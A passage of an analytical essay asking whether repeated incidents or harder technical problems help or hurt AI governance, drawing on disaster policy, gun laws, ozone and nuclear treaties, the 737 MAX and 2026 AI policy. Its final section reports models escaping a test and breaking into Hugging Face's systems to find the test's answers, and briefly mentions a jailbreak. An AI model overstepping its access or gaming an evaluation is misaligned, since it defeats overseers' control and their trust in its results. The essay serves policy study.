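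Yudkowsky and Soares add that even people who take a warning seriously may learn little from it. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They changed the design, and six of the seven spacecraft later sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers often can't find the cause, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Developers may be getting better at such investigations, but the comparison shows a direct link between technical difficulty and governance, because the less people understand how a system works, the less regulators can learn from an incident about what to require.

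### Criteria for an effective warning shot

In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to superintelligence development proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI, one of the most commonly discussed possibilities.

| Criterion | What it requires | A pandemic caused with AI's help |
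| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | The event is plausible | Plausible, because AI can already help more people develop dangerous pathogens |
| Timely | There is still time to act afterwards | Uncertain, because the pandemic could exhaust governments while AI development continued |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It changes people's beliefs | Yes |
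| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A good proposal and its advocates are ready | Depends on earlier work, not on the event |

A pandemic would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen that someone designed with AI might look natural. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that led to the pathogen, but it might have deleted those conversations or prefer to keep them secret. A careful attacker would also split the work among several models or use one that no company monitors.

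A backlash against AI is doubtful even if everybody blames AI for a pandemic. Scientists would probably use AI to develop vaccines, and companies could argue that the world needs better AI to defend itself. The most natural reform would be better preparation for pandemics, which would save lives but do nothing about misaligned AI.

Other events fail to prompt government action for different reasons. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated and more destructive, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community, while the Colonial Pipeline attack caused petrol queues and panic buying and directly involved the White House. If that is typical, public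 alarm depends more on disruption to daily life than on how serious the technical problem is.

Frequent failures also don't fit the criteria of suddenness and surprise. If a hard alignment problem produced small incidents every month, people might get used to them. One spectacular accident in a world where alignment is easy could then provoke a stronger reaction than dozens of modest ones in a world where it is hard.

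The advocates concluded that there may well be no warning shot that brings an appropriate response. But they want a complete halt, so they count anything less as a failure. If alignment turns out to be easy, a law requiring every developer to test its models carefully might be enough. The advocates also accept that several smaller shocks and imperfect laws could add up to effective governance, given enough time.

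### Do worse disasters bring more reform?

The mobilisation hypothesis holds only if governments respond more strongly to worse failures. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Under an international agreement, governments had graded their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. The researchers compared each country's average grades for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

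They also checked whether each country had suffered unusually many or unusually severe disasters in 2007–2011. They compared each country with its own history, using records of 10,976 events since 1970, because a flood that would be normal in Bangladesh might be a national shock elsewhere. If disasters cause reform, the countries with the worst years should have improved most.

Countries with more severe recent disasters did not report more progress. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. It made little difference whether they compared the disasters with the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Reform was common overall, with about three-quarters of the countries reporting progress.

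The countries in this average differed widely. Japan's losses in the period were 3.4 times its 30-year average and included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, but its average grade did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest improvement of any country. Disasters can evidently lead to reform, but we can't predict from a disaster's size whether it will.

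Officials graded their own governments, which weakens the study. A disaster might also expose faults that officials had missed and lead them to give lower grades, which would hide real improvements. Countries that were already well prepared had less room to improve, although starting grades made no significant difference in the study.

National figures may also miss local reforms. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that in countries with more capacity to adapt, greater economic losses led cities to prepare better for disasters in general and for the type they had just experienced. But where disasters became more frequent, cities did less about the types that had not struck recently. A government that reacted to AI incidents in the same way would guard against the last type of failure but might neglect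 types that had not happened yet.

These results from natural hazards could be too pessimistic about AI, because every country has seen floods before, whereas a serious AI accident might be the first of its kind and change more minds. They could also be too optimistic, because AI companies profit from the technology and can lobby against regulation, while no industry has a similar interest in natural hazards.

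### Reform in the opposite direction

Mass shootings in the United States are closer to AI incidents in that organised groups disagree strongly about how to respond. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states over 25 years. It compares gun legislation in states before and after a mass shooting with legislation in states that had none. Which state has a shooting in a given year is largely chance, so the comparison is good evidence of cause and effect.

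| Outcome in the year after a mass shooting | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Gun bills introduced | 15% more, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state |
| Laws that loosen gun restrictions, Republican legislature | 115% more |
| Laws that loosen gun restrictions, Democratic legislature | No significant effect |
| Laws that tighten gun restrictions | No significant effect |

Mass shootings got legislators to act. They caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills about as much as 125 ordinary gun murders, although that estimate is imprecise. More television coverage was associated with more bills. Legislators responded to how much attention an event received, which had little to do with its share of the total harm.

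The laws that passed, however, mostly went against what gun-control advocates wanted, because their opponents had more power and were better prepared to use the opportunity a shooting created. Republican legislators already favoured looser rules, and argued that armed citizens could stop an attacker. Their supporters were also better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group.

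The researchers could classify only 37% of the laws clearly enough for this part of the analysis, and their method cannot detect laws that a shooting inspired across the whole country. The estimates for laws that tighten restrictions were imprecise, so a moderate effect is possible. Shootings that killed at least ten people increased the number of such laws under both parties, but that finding rests on 11 cases. Gun-control advocates can also become better organised. In a later interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected them to be readier with specific policies than they had been before.

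An AI incident could divide people in a similar way. After a cyberattack by AI agents, some politicians might want to restrict the most capable models, while others might want to fund more of them for defence. Each side could sincerely believe that the attack supported its policy. Which policy passed would depend heavily on who was in power and who had a bill ready.

### What voters reward

Politicians may also prefer to deal with the damage from a disaster rather than prevent the next one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for more than 3,000 US counties between 1988 and 2004. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had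 no detectable effect on the party's vote.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, almost 16 times as much. Further preparedness projects might have prevented less damage per dollar than the average, since governments may have chosen the most urgent projects first.

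If voters treat AI the same way, politicians will gain more from helping the victims of an incident than from preventing the next one. Relying on relief is wasteful when disasters are survivable and recur, and it cannot work if a disaster leaves nobody able to provide it. A very hard alignment problem makes that kind of disaster more likely.

But voters may care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who supported prevention over those who supported relief. In real referendums, proposals to prevent disasters passed as often as other proposals.

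Both findings can be true if voters rarely hear about preparedness. Relief arrives while a disaster is in the news, but floods that levees prevent don't make the news. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, a belief that gives them little reason to publicise prevention. If this explanation is right, a visible AI failure could help by giving politicians an audience for measures that voters already support. It would not help much if the measures were too technical for voters to tell whether anybody had carried them out.

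### Can more failures make up for a harder problem?

Suppose an easy world has one serious incident before very capable AI arrives and a hard world has two. If each incident has a 20% chance of bringing an adequate response, governance succeeds in 20% of easy worlds and 36% of hard ones, as the mobilisation hypothesis predicts. But an adequate response has to be much stronger in a hard world, so each incident there may be less likely to bring one. If the chance is 10% per incident, governance succeeds in 19% of hard worlds, about the same as in easy ones. If it is 5%, governance succeeds in just under 10% of hard worlds, as the compounding hypothesis predicts, even though they have twice as many warnings.

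Evidence from disasters gives little reason to expect that worse incidents would restore the higher chance, and evidence from gun laws suggests that incidents can also make matters worse. Suppose each incident has a 10% chance of making a government restrain AI development and a 10% chance of making it speed development up, and whichever happens first is hard to reverse. More incidents would then raise the chance of both outcomes equally. To make restraint more likely than acceleration, its advocates would have to build support and prepare their proposals before the incidents happen.

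## Did past governance do worse where the technical problem was harder?

Governments have dealt with dangerous technologies before, and their record is a rough test of the two hypotheses. The compounding hypothesis predicts that governments did worst on hard technical problems, while the mobilisation hypothesis predicts that they responded well to hard problems and neglected easy ones.

The table compares seven cases. A remedy counts as easy if people had an affordable one when governments made their main decision.

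| Case | Technical remedy | Visibility of the harm | Time available | Competitive pressure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Easy: test new drugs on animals | Obvious within weeks | Days | Moderate | Recall in 1937, US law in 1938 |
| Ozone depletion | Hard in 1974, easy by about 1986 | Low until 1985, then vivid | Decades | Moderate | US aerosol ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 |
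| Climate change | Hard: replace most sources of energy | Gradual | Decades, but damage accumulates | Strong | Weak treaty in 1997 |
| Control of atomic energy | Hard: separate peaceful from military uses | Obvious | About three years | Extreme | Talks failed in 1946 |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | Easy: test underground | High | Years | Extreme | Partial ban in 1963 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Easy: change the software | None until the first crash | 132 days between crashes | Strong | Grounding in 2019, US law in 2020 |
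| Pandemics | Mostly hard | Obvious, but the cause is often disputed | Unknown | Moderate | US funding pause 2014–2017, new limits in 2025, treaty unfinished |

Governments responded adequately in three of these cases: the drug law, the ozone treaty and the test ban. The test ban counts as a success only if its purpose was to end fallout and not the arms race.

### A visible harm with a simple remedy

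In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance but did not test its safety, which no law required. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and recovered most of the product. It had the power to seize the product because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA could not have seized it.

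Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law since 1933, but it took more than 100 deaths to get one passed. The law, passed in June 1938, eight months after the deaths became known, required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The deaths were needed even though nearly everything else favoured a good law: doctors could name the cause, a few animal tests would have revealed the poison, respectable companies could afford such tests, and a bill was already before Congress.

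### Why the ozone treaty worked better than the climate treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any damage yet, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told the US Senate that the idea was "purely speculative".

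*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays. Sprays were the easy part of the problem because people could readily do without them. Refrigerators and air conditioners were much harder to change.

For several years little else happened. European governments listened to producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, which exported CFCs and feared the cost of switching. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions, so American restraint had given part of the market to rivals. In 1982 some American negotiators said they would not have supported the aerosol ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

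The harm then became visible and the remedy became affordable at almost the same time. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and the "hole" drew public attention. By 1986 American producers had made significant progress on substitutes. DuPont backed international limits, probably in part because it expected to sell the substitutes abroad. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut it by 95% and a European one to freeze it. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out. The United States and the European Union had ended nearly all CFC production and imports by 1996, with limited economic disruption, according to Resources' *the successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion*.

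The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called on rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to slightly below 1990 levels. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, and global emissions kept rising. The United States, which had pushed hardest for the ozone treaty, resisted the climate treaty, while Europe, which had been more reluctant about ozone, now wanted limits. The same governments did well on ozone and badly on climate within about a decade, so a general difference in competence or concern for the environment can't explain the different results.

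Sunstein's explanation is that each government compared the costs and benefits to its own country. The table gives estimates for the United States that were influential at the time.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if all parties comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if only the United States acts | $1,373 billion | About zero |

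On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so it didn't face the prisoner's dilemma that makes rivals race in some of the game models. But if it had been the only country to cut greenhouse gases, it would have paid a great deal for almost no benefit.

Cheap substitutes are only part of the explanation. If the Montreal Protocol had cost $325 billion, its expected benefits would still have been 11 times its cost. If the Kyoto Protocol had cost only $21 billion, its expected benefits would still have been too small to cover that. (The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but inflation in between was too low to change either conclusion.)

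However, the lack of substitutes also helps explain why Kyoto's benefits looked so small. In the economists' estimates, the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it required modest cuts from rich countries and none from China or India. Deeper cuts would have meant replacing much of the world's energy supply. Magraw (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, stresses that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion, so the measures against it must be broader and deeper. With cheap substitutes, negotiators could have asked for larger cuts, and the treaty would have offered greater benefits at a lower cost.

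Magraw also denies that cost-benefit analysis can meaningfully settle whether to ratify a climate treaty. Sunstein accepts that the numbers depend on contentious assumptions, such as how much weight to give future generations, and claims only that officials had a rough sense of the numbers. Later events support the view that substitutes matter. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90%, and China, which had no obligation under Kyoto to cut emissions, built more solar power than any other country.

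For AI, the equivalent of a CFC substitute would be an alignment method that developers could use without losing much speed or capability. Without one, governments would have to ask for something closer to the emissions cuts required under the Kyoto Protocol.

### Why a test ban succeeded where atomic control had failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, told a new United Nations commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Only the United States had atomic bombs, and Baruch offered to give them up eventually. In return, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and no country could veto punishment for violations.

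Such an offer would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that a spectacularly dangerous technology can turn radical proposals into official policy, especially when people feel that ordinary politics has failed. The danger pushed governments to make such proposals, but they didn't reach an agreement.

One obstacle was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium and other resources in the Soviet Union, while the Americans kept their bombs. If the Americans had walked away after the survey, they would have learned Soviet secrets and given up very little. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be sure the Soviet Union was not secretly building a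 bomb.

Inspections might have reduced the mistrust, but inspectors with enough access to find a secret bomb programme would also have learned where a country's most important factories were. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this conflict between transparency and security may sometimes be impossible to resolve.

The lack of a technical fix made the conflict worse. The uranium and plutonium that fuel power stations can also be used in bombs. The American experts who drafted an earlier version of the plan hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other material so that it would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Countries could then have run their own reactors with little supervision. But fuel can't be denatured in the way they hoped, so countries needed far more intrusive governance to control it reliably.

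In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed for several other reasons. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both saw the talks mainly as an opportunity for propaganda. Baruch also made the plan more hawkish, partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the experts. So the plan might have failed even if there had been a way to denature fuel.

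Governments later tried smaller measures. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of this kind may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology.

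The United States and the Soviet Union were still intense rivals when they negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. But each could easily verify the treaty from outside the other's territory. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust across borders, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting some of it. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have required inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. When negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, they reached agreement in less than two weeks.

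Leaving out underground tests also gave both countries another way to keep developing weapons. Neither had to reveal a secret site or give up a bomb first. Voters also had a reason to care, because scientists had found radioactive strontium from atmospheric tests in children's teeth.

To reach agreement, governments left most of the nuclear danger outside the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for two decades. Governments had solved the part of the problem that had a verifiable remedy and required them to give up little.

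This comparison involves the same rivals, but other conditions had changed. Stalin had died, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders on both sides. Even so, the contents of the two agreements explain much of the difference in outcome, because negotiators in 1963 still failed to agree on the part that required inspections.

Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. AI is already widespread in the economy, and other countries cannot observe its development as easily as a nuclear test. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more, but they see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage.

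### A simple flaw that regulators did not see

The Boeing 737 MAX is evidence against the view that governance fails because the technical problem is hard. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. It responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this was quicker than developing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, even though the plane had two.

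Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manual. It had a commercial reason to play down the system, because it had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety review to Boeing's own employees. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful during testing, key FAA officials didn't find out.

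In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. Its analysts then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

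The fix was simple by aviation standards. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down, and pilots received new training. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and strengthened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

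The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at any time, but it didn't do so until more than four months after the first crash because it didn't properly understand what it was regulating. This neglect of an easy problem fits the mobilisation hypothesis.

But the Boeing case also gives some support to the compounding hypothesis. The flaw was easy to fix but hard for outsiders to see, and commercial rivalry gave Boeing a reason to keep it that way. If a regulator with decades of experience could miss such a simple flaw, regulators would be even more likely to miss one that the developers themselves could not find.

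The FAA did learn to act sooner. When a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency grounded similar planes the next day, although nobody had died.

### Pandemic policy

In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents. One may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, and another contaminated a sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Somebody also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Scientists had been arguing about such work since 2011, when two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets.

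The pause took only months to arrange, since a government can simply stop paying for experiments. It was also easy to reverse. In December 2017, officials replaced it with a review of the riskiest projects, which examined only a handful in the following years.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. The order also paused federal funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. It came more than five years after COVID-19 appeared and three years after Soares judged that pandemic advocates had failed. That judgment now looks premature, but the order did not ban privately funded experiments, and another president could cancel it.

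This remedy was technically trivial, but it was unclear whether the government should use it, and American policy changed direction three times in 11 years. Scientists disagreed about whether the research helps prevent pandemics or might cause one, and nobody could measure either effect well.

The world's governments have been slower. In May 2025 they adopted what the World Health Organization describes as the first Pandemic Agreement, which is legally binding on countries that ratify it. But they put off the most contentious part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they settle that system (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026).

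Member states still haven't finalized the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* counts nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without a deal and says negotiators plan more between January and March 2027. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now hope to have the text ready in May 2027. That would be more than seven years after the start of the pandemic that prompted the agreement, which 60 countries would then have to ratify before it took effect.

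Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want to let people use genetic data from pathogens anonymously. Poorer countries would then have to share the data without any guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Laboratories already know how to share a virus's genetic sequence, so the dispute is mainly over who benefits. AI treaties could stall in the same way even if alignment turns out to be easy.

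### Did rules made in a crisis fit the hazard?

A quick response can still address the wrong danger. The historian Edward Balleisen traces the habit of regulating after a disaster to the mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera of the nineteenth century. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), he treats crises as only one of several triggers for new rules.

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 volume by Balleisen and colleagues, compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards, required more transparency or reorganised their agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) describes its many examples as only "arguably" crisis-driven. That caution is sensible because a reform that follows a disaster may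 already have been under way, as the 1938 drug law partly was.

The table also includes the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and in 1990 Congress required new tankers to have double hulls.

| Crisis | What the new rules covered | What went wrong later, or could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Unsafe new drugs | Companies could still sell drugs that did not work |
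| Exxon Valdez spill, 1989 | Weak tanker hulls | An offshore well blew out in 2010, in a much larger spill |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Funding for one kind of experiment | Workers could still mishandle ordinary samples |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Disclosure and review of aircraft designs | In 2024 a panel blew off because workers had left out its bolts |

The 2014 gain-of-function pause matched its crisis least well. None of the accidents that prompted it had involved gain-of-function research, so it would not have prevented any of them. It may still have been a good policy for other reasons. Advocates already had a proposal, and the accidents gave them a chance to be heard.

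The 1938 drug law best fitted the hazard it was written for, and it also helped with a danger that nobody in Congress had foreseen. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official in charge, repeatedly used the law to demand better evidence of safety. In 1961 doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and by then it had harmed thousands of children in other countries. The law worked against this unfamiliar danger because it required companies to show that a new drug was safe, whereas the double-hull rule only prevented a repeat of the last kind of accident.

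A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, whatever the danger turns out to be. But the drug law depended on tests that could detect a poison. The AI rule would work well if alignment is technically easy. If tests can no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, regulators would have to approve systems on weak evidence or reject them all.

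### How much can seven cases show?

In the comparison, governments succeeded in three of the four cases with an easy remedy and in none of the three with a hard one. This is consistent with the compounding hypothesis, but it could also be luck. If success had nothing to do with difficulty, all three successes would still fall among the four easy cases 11% of the time. That figure rises to 29% if pandemic policy, which is difficult to classify, counts as an easy problem because governments can simply stop funding risky research.

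These cases aren't a random sample, either. People remember disasters and famous treaties but forget hazards that a technical committee dealt with early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses historical cases chosen from moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a reasonable way to learn how policy works, but it can't show how often policy succeeds.

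Its cases also show how easily the result can change. People needed no new technology to avoid the harm from smoking, but tobacco companies drowned out independent research, and weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by the states. Adding tobacco to the original seven cases, as an easy problem with bad governance, raises the 11% to 18%. Bommasani and colleagues also describe pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. If those count as easy problems too, the figure falls to 6%.

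Zaidi and Dafoe likewise warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to study how decision-makers responded to information and formed beliefs, and to put less weight on the outcome. By that standard, we can learn more from the failure to denature nuclear fuel than from the final vote.

Difficulty is also hard to separate from governance, because governance can change how hard a problem is. Replacing CFCs looked hard in 1974 and easy in 1987, partly because the aerosol ban and public concern had given American companies a reason to look for substitutes. Somebody who rated the problem in 1987 would conclude that governments succeeded because it was easy, and would overlook that early regulation had helped make it easy. Early rules for AI might likewise give companies a reason to find cheaper alignment methods, if such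 methods exist.

The comparison's most serious weakness is that every case allowed a second attempt. Congress strengthened the drug law in 1962. Boeing fixed its software after a second crash. Many companies replaced CFCs with chemicals called HCFCs, but Opinio Juris' *Montreal versus Kyoto* (2007) points out that these still did some damage to the ozone layer and warmed the climate. Governments then had to phase out HCFCs too, and had time to do so.

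Suppose a government has a 30% chance of getting its response right at each attempt. With three attempts, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. A historian who looked only at the final results would judge it more than twice as reliable as it is on a single attempt. The historical record also leaves out the worst possible failures, such as the nuclear arms race ending in a war that left few historians to write about it.

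How much this matters depends on the kind of technical difficulty. Governments may get several attempts, as they did with drugs and aircraft, if developers can correct their mistakes in the next model. But if a flaw stays hidden until nobody can correct it, governments would have to get their first response right on a problem harder than any of the seven.

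## How did governments and companies respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

The seven cases all involve other technologies, but in 2026 there was a partial test with AI itself. AI companies announced models that could break into other organisations' computers, and then admitted that some models had done so without being told to. The harm was small, so there was still time to respond. The important features of each response are how soon it came, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether it dealt with alignment or another danger, such as criminals misusing AI.

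### A licensing idea becomes a voluntary order

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested that the government could license AI models much as the FDA approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

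Little of that idea survived in the draft executive order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21, which made government review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. A company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned overnight against even this draft, and Trump cancelled the signing. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

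Trump signed a new version of the order without a ceremony on June 2, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. It shortened the review period to 30 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary, while others in the talks wanted to make it mandatory.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had little to do with alignment. It put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models qualified for review, using classified tests of how well they could hack. A model's hacking skill doesn't show whether it will do what its users intend. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models for security risks before release.

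Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the review process. On August 4 they were still going through a draft with the companies, and the White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Competition helped to weaken the order, as the compounding hypothesis predicts. It is less clear that fear of China was the main reason. Longer reviews would have delayed AI companies and cost them money, so their executives had a motive to invoke China whether or not they were worried about it.

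### A binding order that lasted 18 days

On June 12, the US government issued a much stronger order to Anthropic. It used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

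Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific reason for the directive but seemed to have learned of a jailbreak. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said that applying the same standard to every company would therefore halt essentially all new releases.

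This is only Anthropic's account. Its products were off the market, and it was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. But whatever the details of the jailbreak, if no developer can meet a standard, a regulator has to stop everybody, make exceptions or back down. Technical difficulty can therefore weaken governance even when officials have all the power they need.

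The order also confirms that a government with existing legal authority can take a leading model out of use within hours. Officials also got OpenAI to limit a release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. Both interventions concerned what people might do with a model that obeyed them, and Nolan describes them as having few rules and little transparency. Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process based on technical facts.

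### Bills and a letter in July

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had asked the models to attack anyone.

Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, citing the Hugging Face incident, according to Asianet Newsable. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that ignored such an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced the same day. That bill would require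 audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

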